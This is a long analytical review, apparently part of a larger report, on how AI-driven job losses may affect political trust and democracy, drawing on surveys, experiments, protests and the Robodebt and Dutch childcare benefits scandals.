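Automation has probably cost more jobs than offshoring (moving jobs abroad), but it has been less politically contentious. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) reports that Americans are more likely to favour authoritarian leaders when companies move jobs overseas than when machines threaten those jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) as showing that candidates' promises to protect workers win less support when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring or immigration.

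One explanation is that people care about who gains from their loss. In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue that offshoring has strong political effects because, unlike automation, it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders. Foreign workers can seem to gain at the expense of people at home, whereas a robot can't, and its owner may be the local employer.

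Battiston and colleagues add that politicians do not yet know who will win and lose from AI in the long run, so campaigning on AI is risky. They suggest that AI may not polarise voters as past economic shocks did. However, their survey dates from late 2024, and the explanation by Baccini and colleagues gives a reason to expect change. A handful of companies build the leading AI systems, and their chief executives are famous and very rich. If voters come to see these executives as the group that gains from AI, it could become as divisive as offshoring. Politicians could also blame foreign AI models for job losses at home.

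### What losing a job does to trust and social life

Researchers study whether people still trust their neighbours and join in local life by following the same people for years, because elections reveal little about either. The University of Manchester's *Being 'laid off' leads to a decade of distrust* (2015) describes research by the sociologist James Laurence on 6,840 British adults, all born in March 1958. Laurence compared their answers at 33 and at 50. Those who had lost a job between those ages through redundancy, restructuring or something similar were 4.5% less likely to express trust in other people at 50. Among those for whom work was central to their identity, the figure was 7%. The loss of trust lasted at least nine years, and finding a new job did not repair it.

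These effects are modest for each person but could add up if many people lost their jobs. However, *How persistent is generalised trust*, which used another large British survey, found that people's trust changes but tends to return to its long-term level. The two findings are compatible if job loss affects trust for an unusually long time. Firms also choose whom to lay off, so people who lose their jobs may differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect trust.

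The effect of job loss on trust also varies by country. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's report *Three Worlds of Trust* noted that researchers had by then found lasting scars on social trust from unemployment only in Britain and the United States, which have relatively limited welfare states. Germany is a partial exception. After reunification, a public agency called the Treuhand privatised East Germany's state-owned firms, causing mass layoffs. Kellermann (2024), in *Trust we lost*, found that East Germans who lost their jobs had lower trust, less interest in politics and weaker attachment to mainstream democratic parties, and reported such differences up to 30 years after reunification. But these workers had unusually good reason to connect their loss with the state, because a public agency carried out the layoffs while a whole political order was collapsing.

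Job loss can also reduce participation in community life. *Job Displacement and Social Participation*, by the sociologists Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard, used more than 45 years of data from Wisconsin. According to Pacific Standard's *Lose Your Job, Lose Contact With Your Community*, workers who had been laid off at least once were 35% less likely to be involved in community or social organisations than those who had never been laid off. The effect appeared among people who lost a job in their prime earning years but not among those close to retirement.

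Lower income and worse mental health after the job loss explained very little of the drop in participation, so money alone might not bring people back to their clubs and churches. This gives some support to Oren Cass's objection to replacing jobs with cheques. But losing a job near retirement, when leaving work is normal, apparently did not reduce participation. If people withdraw because they are ashamed of being out of work when others aren't, the effect might weaken in a society where many people had no job. Brand and Burgard could not test this, because most people around the displaced workers they studied were still employed.

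### The job market under AI

By late 2026 there was no mass unemployment in the United States. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put the unemployment rate at 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled. But *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

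The cause is disputed. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US point to AI as a possible explanation, and the losses are in the kind of work that AI does best. But the decline began when ChatGPT was only a few months old and few companies had reorganised their work around it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain at least the early part of the decline. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020.

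A narrower measure counts only the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That is small for a country where employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. The count could be too low, because firms may not announce that AI is the reason, or too high, because firms may cite AI when the real reason is falling sales, which would worry investors more.

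The shortfall in white-collar jobs comes mainly from firms hiring fewer people, which is what Drago and Laine expected from AI. The research on trust is harder to apply here because Laurence, Kellermann, and Brand and Burgard all studied people who had lost a job. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and gets no offer has lost no workplace or colleagues, and has no particular employer to blame. The disappointment may harm trust as much as losing a job does, or more, but these studies did not measure it.

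### Protest, attacks and official fears

The most visible opposition to AI so far has been less about lost jobs than about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Many Americans object to them, and MacLeod (2026), a journalist strongly critical of the industry, lists complaints about electricity bills, water use and noise. These burdens fall on a particular town, whose residents can attend a planning meeting or block a road. Like a threshing machine, and unlike a chatbot, a data centre gives protesters a local target. Residents also object that companies and officials go ahead without their consent. This is a complaint about input and throughput legitimacy, which lower electricity bills would not fully answer.

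Other protesters fear what more powerful AI will do. In the summer of 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, went to jail for blocking OpenAI's entrance with two other members of the group StopAI. She had refused to leave when the police broke up the blockade. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) describes her as the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against the development of AI. The district attorney presented the verdict as a rejection of protest that endangers public safety, while Kaufmyn said she had wanted to sound the alarm.

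Holdo, a political scientist who wrote a book defending disruptive protest, argues that such protest helps sustain democracy by forcing people to confront problems they would rather ignore. On that view, the blockade was an appeal to the public, not a sign that Kaufmyn rejected democratic government. Other citizens may disagree if protesters stop them from getting to work. One conviction is little evidence of how protesters or other citizens regard the courts.

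Wilkins reports in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis* that a 20-year-old firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In the same article, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues that AI creates the structural conditions that have historically accompanied the start of political violence. He points to data centres that towns never agreed to, constant surveillance by private security firms and large government subsidies for technology companies. He also expects better security for executives to shift the danger to other targets, which may include researchers on open campuses, the substations that power well-guarded company campuses, or the local politicians who approved a data centre.

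The argument about targets is plausible and useful to anyone planning security. The evidence needed to test the claim about conditions does not yet exist. Unpopular building projects, surveillance and subsidies are common, and political violence is rare, so most places with these conditions will see none. A test would have to show that attacks are more frequent where the conditions are worse, as Caprettini and Voth did with machines and riots. They had data on about 3,000 incidents. There have been too few attacks on AI companies and their staff for such a comparison, and the motives of a single young man with a firebomb may reveal little about anyone else.

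Some officials expect worse. MacLeod describes more than 1,000 pages of leaked documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which the magazine WIRED reviewed. In one, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that upheaval from AI over the next five years "may fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and violent extremism, especially in large cities. MacLeod concludes that Washington is preparing for widespread riots against AI.

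The quoted warning is weaker than that conclusion because it concerns only what may happen. It also comes from a bureau that assesses threats, which gets more blame for missing a danger than for listing one that never arrives. The documents are therefore better evidence of how security agencies think than of how likely riots are. That thinking can still affect how the government treats people. MacLeod reports that the government already uses AI to identify people it calls anti-AI extremists. If officials treat ordinary opponents of a data centre as potential terrorists, those opponents will have a new and reasonable cause to distrust the government.

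### Where the comparison with the past may fail

Threshing machines, robots and Chinese imports mostly displaced manual workers. AI also affects programmers, lawyers and accountants, who tend to have more savings, vote more often and know better how to lobby or sue. They might be more likely to turn to politics and the courts than to arson. How they would vote is less clear, because people with degrees have been less inclined to support the radical right. They may also feel more betrayed, because they spent years on the education that was supposed to protect them.

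Past shocks were concentrated in certain regions, while AI can affect office work everywhere at once. This could make unrest more likely, because displaced workers would have nowhere to go like the factory towns that drew labourers away from parishes with threshing machines. It could also make unrest less likely, because office workers scattered across many suburbs and turned down by different employers would find it harder to act together than the Swing rioters did. The rioters lived close together, shared a grievance and could see the machine responsible.

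The method behind much of this evidence also fails when a shock hits everywhere. Autor and colleagues compared political change in districts more exposed to imports with change in less exposed ones. If imports had hit every district equally, they would have found no effect, however much national politics had changed. Their figures therefore can't simply be scaled up to estimate how AI would affect a whole country.

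AI may also spread much faster. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, 44 years before the riots, and the surge in Chinese imports took most of a decade. Faster change leaves workers less time to retrain and governments less time to respond. Caprettini and Voth conclude that rapid, regionally concentrated job losses can quickly lead to violence. But job losses from AI might be rapid without being regionally concentrated, and their data cannot separate the effect of speed from that of concentration.

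The famous cases are also a biased sample, because unrest like the Swing riots gets more attention than the technologies that replaced telephone operators and secretaries peacefully. Caprettini and Voth say that technological unemployment has rarely caused unrest so far. They attribute this partly to recent technologies displacing small groups gradually and often creating skilled jobs. Threshing machines did neither, since they took the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and women and boys could operate them. Whether AI resembles the threshing machine in this respect depends on how much new work it creates for people, and it is too early to tell from the 2026 figures.

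## Surveys and survey experiments on AI, jobs and democracy

AI could affect politics before it takes many jobs if enough people expect it to take them. Researchers have measured this expectation in surveys. In experiments, they have also given people different accounts of AI and then asked them about politics.

### What people expect from AI

In late 2024 Battiston and colleagues asked 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy how AI would change the number of jobs over the next five years. About two-thirds expected a decrease and about a quarter an increase. Many people's views seem weakly held. When asked for their opinion on AI and work in their own words, about 30% didn't know or gave no clear answer. Given three descriptions of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24% picked the correct one, fewer than would have done so by guessing.

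*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* sorts people by how they think AI affects the economy. The largest group, 37.5%, thought AI replaces workers' skills, lowers employment and wages, and benefits only firms. Another 33.5% thought it complements workers' skills and helps firms and consumers in at least some ways. The rest were sceptical or very unsure. People in the largest group tended to favour taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration, possibly because they see immigrants as competitors for a shrinking number of jobs. If so, fear of AI could strain relations between social groups even if people don't blame immigrants for the technology.

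*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, by the American think tank EIG, found that workers who don't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely to call it a threat to jobs than workers who do. One explanation EIG offers is that using AI makes people notice its limits, in which case users may become more worried as AI improves. Another is that users learn how AI can help them, which is closer to the argument of *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In western Europe, workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects from it, so exposure might weaken support for redistribution.

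In Groundwork Collaborative's *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace*, a poll with Ipsos, majorities of American workers also expected the benefits of AI to go mainly to high earners. Groundwork Collaborative is an advocacy group that campaigns on inequality, so it had an interest in this result. But Baccini and colleagues would expect a shock to become divisive when voters have an idea of who will gain from AI, and if the poll is right, many already do.

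Trust in AI depends partly on what it is used for. *Beyond Positive Response Rates* reports that 43% of people in the European Union took a positive view of using AI to gather information on job applicants, and 50% a negative one. People may also use AI that they don't much trust, which *Beyond the machine* calls a "trust paradox", so widespread use does not show that the public trusts AI. Attitudes also vary by region. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, describes work by Neudert, Knuutila and Howard on a 2020 survey in 142 countries, which found large regional gaps in awareness of AI and trust in it, including a divide between East and West. That survey is too old to show how much people trust AI now, but it is a good reason not to assume that American or European answers hold worldwide.

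### Fear for jobs and satisfaction with democracy

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, tested whether expecting job losses changes what people think of democracy. They first used a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Tognetti (2026), in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*, dates the survey to April and May 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It appears to be the Eurobarometer survey also used in *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge*, because the dates and number of respondents match. The Eurobarometer survey covered the 27 EU members and 11 other countries or territories, including Turkey, Norway and the United Kingdom.

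On average, respondents leaned only slightly towards the view that AI replaces more jobs than it creates. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives the average as 3.16 on a five-point scale and calls this well above the midpoint of 3. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), from the Munich university where Granulo works, says most people hold this view. That may be true, but the average doesn't establish it, since many people could have chosen the middle answer.

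Granulo and colleagues found that people who saw AI as replacing jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, for example in discussions or civic participation. The link remained when they controlled for people's politics, attitudes to technology, and social and demographic background.

Still, people who are gloomy in general might think badly of both AI and democracy. EIG's survey partly supports this explanation. Workers were 18 to 26 points more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs if they doubted that society appreciates hard work, thought good jobs were scarce or disliked how their careers had gone. Distrust of government could also make people worry about AI, since someone who thinks the government serves the rich has reason to expect that it will let companies replace workers.

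To separate these explanations, Granulo and colleagues ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned participants to read either that AI will replace human labour or that it will create new jobs. Random assignment meant the two groups should have been about equally pessimistic beforehand. Among 1,202 people in the United Kingdom, those who read about job losses reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. The researchers found the same among 1,200 people in the United States. Both samples were nationally representative, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. The evidence is considerably stronger than in an earlier preprint, which had only one experiment, with 400 Americans.

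The experiments compared the bleak account with a hopeful one, and no group received neither. They therefore can't show whether the bleak account lowered trust or the hopeful one raised it. They also can't show how trust would change if politicians talked less about job losses.

The size of the effect is also puzzling. ScienceBlog calls it "very large" without giving a number. By the usual convention, even a "large" effect means a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between the groups. That is several times the fall in trust in parliament that followed discontent with the chancellor in Menzner and Schweizer's German panel. It is more plausible that participants were partly describing how they would feel in the future they had just read about than that a short text about AI did so much damage to their trust in the democracy they live in. The phrase "erosion of trust" is consistent with this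 reading, although the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* simply describes the result as lower trust in democratic institutions.

Satisfaction with democracy is a rather loose measure of the "democratic legitimacy" in the paper's title. A person can be dissatisfied with how democracy works because they want more of it. So the European data are better evidence that people who fear for jobs are unhappy with the political system than that they deny its right to rule.

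Fear for jobs may also affect some workers' politics more than others'. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and grouped workers by what they valued most in their jobs. About a third valued the work itself, 26% the pay, 23% the company of other people and 17% the status. Those who worked mainly for pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects to begin with, but expecting AI to harm jobs in one's own industry was associated with a larger increase in political pessimism among the other three groups. In the United Kingdom, where Jacobs asked additional questions, the same was true of the belief that the political system is "rigged".

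This fits the argument that people who lose their work lose more than income, and it suggests that the political reaction may be strongest among those whom money would compensate least. However, the findings are correlations and are open to the same objections as the European ones. Jacobs also has a position at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

### Political speeches about AI

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment on what happens when politicians campaign on AI. They randomly assigned people to read one of three invented speeches or none. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised to promote AI and automation while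 protecting workers. Participants who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

The researchers then asked whether policymakers should intervene on AI and automation, and whether the participant would sign a petition on Change.org. Each of the three petitions matched one of the three speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign one of the petitions. The table gives the change in each figure, in percentage points, among people who read a speech.

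| Speech | Wanted intervention | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no clear change |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore true of only two of the speeches. The pessimistic speech persuaded more people that the government should act, but it did not change overall willingness to sign. It did raise willingness by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people not in employment, education or training. These groups probably overlap, because the second is so large that it must include many pensioners. Battiston and colleagues also looked at more than a dozen groups, so a few such results could be due to chance.

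The finding that political messages reduce polarisation needs a similar qualification. Battiston and colleagues measured polarisation as four times the share of people who chose the optimistic petition times the share who chose the pessimistic one. This index is 1 if half choose each petition and 0 if either petition gets no support. It was 0.095 lower after the balanced speech than after no speech, and 0.037 lower after the optimistic one, but 0.013 higher after the pessimistic one. The index also measures only which policies people support, so it would not detect a rise in hostility between supporters and opponents of AI, which would matter more for social cohesion.

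The speeches mostly weakened the views people already held. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. This is encouraging for democratic debate, since people on both sides seem to have taken an opposing argument seriously. This openness may be temporary, because few parties have taken a clear position on AI, so voters do not yet have party loyalties to defend on the issue.

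### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies do not conflict on trust. Battiston and colleagues asked how much people trusted the government, parties, unions and tech tycoons, but do not report whether the speeches changed the answers. People can also trust the government less and still want it to intervene, perhaps because they think it has been doing too little.

The two studies' findings on political engagement are harder to reconcile than their different designs might suggest. Granulo and colleagues found that a bleak account made people less willing to engage than a hopeful one did. In the other study's closest comparison, by contrast, people who read the pessimistic speech were about 3.8 points more willing to sign a petition than people who read the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues do not report a test of this gap, but with more than 2,600 people in each group it is probably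 too big to be chance.

The most plausible explanation is that the texts implied different things about politics. Each speech came from a politician who promised to act, and the petitions offered an easy way to support that promise. Granulo and colleagues described a future in which AI replaces human labour. People who expect to lose their work may feel that politics is pointless if the loss seems inevitable, but want to take part if somebody offers to prevent it. Signing a petition also takes much less effort and hope than helping to design technology policy. Neither study tested this explanation directly. A test would hold the predicted job losses constant and vary only whether the text described them as avoidable.

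Granulo suggests a similar remedy. He thinks communication could change people's beliefs by stressing that AI's effect on work is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. The experiments support the narrower claim that a text about AI creating jobs leads to better answers than a text about AI replacing them. The closest thing to a test of the remedy is the balanced speech, which called the future uncertain, promised "thoughtful interventions" and reduced willingness to sign. People may have concluded that someone was already dealing with the problem sensibly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes another discouraging result. In a 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues, general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust in government AI projects. Existing trust in government and worries about privacy mattered more.

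The reassurance might also be false. If AI does replace a great many workers, a campaign that persuaded them their jobs were safe would protect trust for a while but leave them unprepared, and they might trust the government less when they found out.

### Workers who watch AI do their own tasks

The speeches that Battiston and colleagues used had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, who had earlier linked robots to support for the radical right, worked with the political scientist Aina Gallego on a more personal test, *What if you see it?*, which was an unpublished manuscript in 2025. According to FBK-IRVAPP's summary of the study, earlier research had found that workers displaced by routine automation were often unaware of where the risk to their jobs came from. The new study made the source of the risk obvious.

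The European University Institute (EUI) in Florence describes an experiment with about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States. They came from 98 occupations directly exposed to generative AI, which produces text and images. Some watched a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. On average, the video made them more optimistic about the technology's impact, but a substantial share felt more threatened.

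Workers who felt threatened became more supportive of regulating technology and of redistribution, and warmer towards "backlash" parties. Optimistic workers became less supportive of both policies. Battiston and colleagues instead describe the study as finding more support for restrictive measures, such as an automation tax, but no effect on support for ordinary redistribution. The manuscript may have changed between versions, so the result on regulation is safer to rely on than the one on redistribution.

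Because the researchers assigned the video at random, they could estimate its average effect. They did not assign people to feel threatened, so the experiment alone cannot show that feeling threatened caused the change in politics. Workers who felt threatened may have differed from the others in savings, skill or temperament, and those differences could also affect how they respond politically.

Even so, the invented speeches, which gave general messages about AI, brought people's views closer together or left them about as far apart, while seeing AI do their own work seems to have divided people. More workers now see this every day in their jobs. They include people in skilled office jobs, who are at the centre of the study according to TSE's *What if you see it?* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Gallego. If some of them gain and others in the same profession lose, AI could create political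 divisions within the educated middle class that automation and trade did not.

### How long the effects last and whether people act on them

Survey experiments usually measure attitudes within minutes of showing participants a single text or video. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again between December 2024 and January 2025, a couple of months after the first survey, and found that the speeches no longer had a detectable effect on policy views. A sample of that size would probably have revealed the pessimistic speech's 6.7-point effect if it had lasted, but could have missed a smaller one. Much else had happened between the two surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government.

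News about AI could have a lasting effect even if its effect in an experiment is short-lived. Outside experiments, people may hear every week for years, from friends as well as politicians, that AI will take their jobs, and repetition could make the belief last. But they also hear replies, and they can ignore the subject altogether, which Battiston and colleagues did not allow their participants to do. One exposure to one message therefore gives little idea of the effect of a long public argument, and could overstate or understate it.

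Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% (320 people) did so when given a link to their chosen one at the end of the survey. The delay may explain some of the gap, since the polling company did not allow the link to appear straight after the question. The people who signed also had different preferences from those who said they would. The balanced petition got 52% of the signatures and the optimistic one only 12%, whereas among people who had read no speech, the balanced and pessimistic petitions had been about equally popular.

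This gap makes Granulo and colleagues' result on willingness to engage harder to interpret. If most people who say they are willing would never have acted, a text can reduce stated willingness without changing what anyone does. But a small change among the few who do act could matter a good deal to a campaign.

Reading about job losses is also a poor substitute for losing a job, and no ethical experiment could take away participants' work or income. The studies of redundancies cover real losses, but they lack the experiments' random assignment and so give weaker evidence about cause. Surveys of the same workers before and after AI changes their jobs would combine some of the strengths of both.

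## Experiments and cases on AI in government decisions

Governments already use software to assess taxes, pay benefits and look for fraud, and advanced AI could do much more of this work. In Ray's model of science funding, an agency's legitimacy depended on how readily the public accepted AI review. Researchers have measured this kind of acceptance by describing a public decision to people and varying who makes it. Failures of automated administration in Australia and the Netherlands add a kind of evidence experiments can't provide, because the decisions affected real people.

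### Who makes the decision

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 572 members of a German online panel answered questions about the European Union's annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. One group read that EU politicians decide the budget, another that an AI system does, and a third that AI suggests decisions and politicians pass them. The table compares the two arrangements involving AI with politicians alone, in points on a five-point scale.

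| What participants rated | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Having a say (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fair and appropriate process (throughput) | −0.35 | no clear difference |
| Reaching the EU's goals (output) | −0.22 | no clear difference |
| Accepting the decision (output) | −0.35 | no clear difference |

The output ratings are the most surprising, because Starke and Lünich had expected AI to do better than politicians at reaching goals, and the budget was the same in every version. People's opinion of a result seems to depend partly on who produced it, so a government that used AI to get better results might not get full credit for them. People also didn't think they had much influence to lose to AI, since politicians alone scored only 1.90 out of 5 for input. The panelists were volunteers, and 59% had a university-level education, so the exact figures may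 not hold for Germans in general.

The same researchers later tested a more local decision with a broader sample. In *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke 2026), 1,205 Germans read about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, AI proposed the sites using data that included how well local people accepted wind power. In the other, a citizens' council proposed them. A regional authority made the final decision in both. People rated the council 0.23 points higher on input, but there was no detectable difference between the two in ratings of the process or the results.

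This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a citizens' council gives people more of a say than ordinary planning does. AI might have done as well as a normal planning office on input too. Some participants also read a quotation from the economics minister describing energy as a weapon, which tested whether a sense of emergency makes people more willing to accept AI. The quotation had no detectable effect, but the survey took place in summer 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many Germans probably already saw energy as a security issue.

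Opinions of wind power mattered more to people's ratings than who proposed the sites. People who were one point more favourable to wind power rated their acceptance of the decision 0.88 points higher and the process 0.48 points higher. Ratings of a procedure therefore partly reflect whether people like its purpose.

Both experiments suggest that Germans are fairly willing to let AI advise officials who make the final decision. But both took place before ChatGPT was released, and only the EU budget experiment included an option for AI to decide alone.

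Human involvement can also make a decision seem less reasonable. *Power in the Loop*, a 2026 conference paper, asked respondents about China's Health Code, which assessed people's infection risk during the pandemic. Respondents judged an order to quarantine when they were confident they posed no risk. They were less likely to call the order reasonable if officials had taken part in the decision than if software alone had made it. Women, ethnic minorities and people with rural residence registration were especially likely to favour full automation, while Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement.

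The likely explanation is that some people expect officials to discriminate against them and others expect a favour. Fear of criticising the state probably doesn't explain the result, since it would make people more reluctant to criticise officials than software. A human check seems to add legitimacy only if people trust the humans who carry it out. This fits a 2024 Thai study, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government.

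### Better service and a felt loss of control

Even a favourable description of government AI can make people feel less in control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions had officials doing the work as they do now, others had AI doing routine tasks with clear benefits, and the rest mentioned the same benefits but added a risk. The risk was that the government might become unable to manage without AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody might be able to see how it reached them.

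Average trust in government was 3.21 on a seven-point scale when people read about officials doing the work, and 3.71 when they read about AI doing it with benefits. The feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description added any of the risks, this feeling rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level when officials did the work alone. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

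Wuttke and colleagues explain this with principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone delegates a task to an agent they can't fully supervise. The usual worry is that the agent will pursue its own interests. With AI, the state may also lose the staff and skills it would need to take the work back. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains lead governments to use AI more widely, until citizens notice the risks and lose trust.

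The rise in trust is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes quick and good decisions, and the favourable description had just told people about AI's benefits. A text about faster human officials might have raised trust too. No one read about human officials whose decisions are secret or impossible to appeal, so the sharp fall in trust may reflect a dislike of unaccountable decisions in general. The experiment also didn't follow people over time, so "failure by success" remains a prediction. The loss of control under the favourable description is stronger evidence, because that text mentioned no risks.

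### Robodebt

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme tried to recover welfare payments that the government thought people should not have received. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry's report, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme, which relied heavily on "income averaging". People had reported their income to the welfare agency every fortnight, but the tax office's records covered the whole year, so the scheme assumed that each person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

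Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits. Their income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would make it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight they were out of work, although they had reported everything correctly.

The system then sent a notice asking the person to explain the difference. People often had to find payslips from years earlier, and if they couldn't, the department could demand repayment based on the average. In effect, the department left people to prove that they owed nothing, and debt collectors pursued some of them.

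Appeals worked for individuals but did not stop the Robodebt scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases. These decisions were not public and did not bind the department in other cases, so it could lose a case and still send other people the same kind of notice. The scheme had attracted heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based only on averaged income until November 2019.

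The New Daily (2023) reported that the Robodebt scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Other counts are higher. Jones's *Fearful and forceless* gives A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, which includes money the government demanded but never collected. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, though it comes from a government that was criticising its predecessor.

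The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. In the preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner described income averaging without other evidence as patently unreliable.

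Holding individuals responsible took longer. The commissioner referred six people to the national anti-corruption commission, which at first decided not to investigate. It later reopened the matter and heard 39 witnesses in private, according to an opinion article in Independent Australia, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*. Closed hearings may protect a later prosecution, but they also prevent the public from seeing how the state judges its own officials.

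An inquiry can establish what officials did, but not how much trust the government lost as a result. The Labor Party promised a royal commission into Robodebt before the 2022 election and won, but voters had many other reasons to want a change. To the extent that Robodebt affected the vote, some people acted on their anger by replacing the government, which Easton would call a loss of specific support.

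### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch system was more sophisticated because it used a model that learned from past cases. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used the model to score each claim by how likely it was to contain errors or fraud, and for some years the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials checked the claims with the highest scores, but the model's output didn't include the reasons for a score.

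Its scores were dangerous because the rules were harsh. If parents had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution or lacked a document, the authority could demand the whole year's allowance back, often thousands or tens of thousands of euros. Parents it labelled fraudulent could also lose access to ordinary repayment plans. Appeals gave little protection because the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

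A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The data protection authority separately found that the use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been affected, and later counts were higher. The state offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each.

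The model caused only part of the damage. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers without establishing that each family had done anything wrong. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such case. A version of the scandal could therefore have happened without machine learning.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that an algorithm's failure can undermine the legitimacy of the institution that delegated decisions to it. The Dutch government's resignation fits this argument, but the evidence on public trust is ambiguous. The prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later. Trust in parliament fell in the following years, but the country also went through pandemic restrictions and a record-long coalition negotiation, so no one knows how much of the fall the scandal caused.

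### What carries over to advanced AI

These cases are poor evidence of how often advanced AI would make mistakes, because both systems were very simple compared with the AI of 2026. Robodebt's central error was an assumption that any clerk could have checked, and the Dutch model only ranked claims. Neither could read a case file, ask a parent for a missing document or explain a decision. Advanced AI could do all of this, and it would probably notice that averages are misleading for people with irregular work.

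They are better evidence of how institutions behave when a system makes mistakes. Officials who ignored lawyers could also ignore a warning from an AI system. Organisations can also give software more authority than its abilities justify. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) points out that machine outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even if the system doesn't understand its role as a human would.

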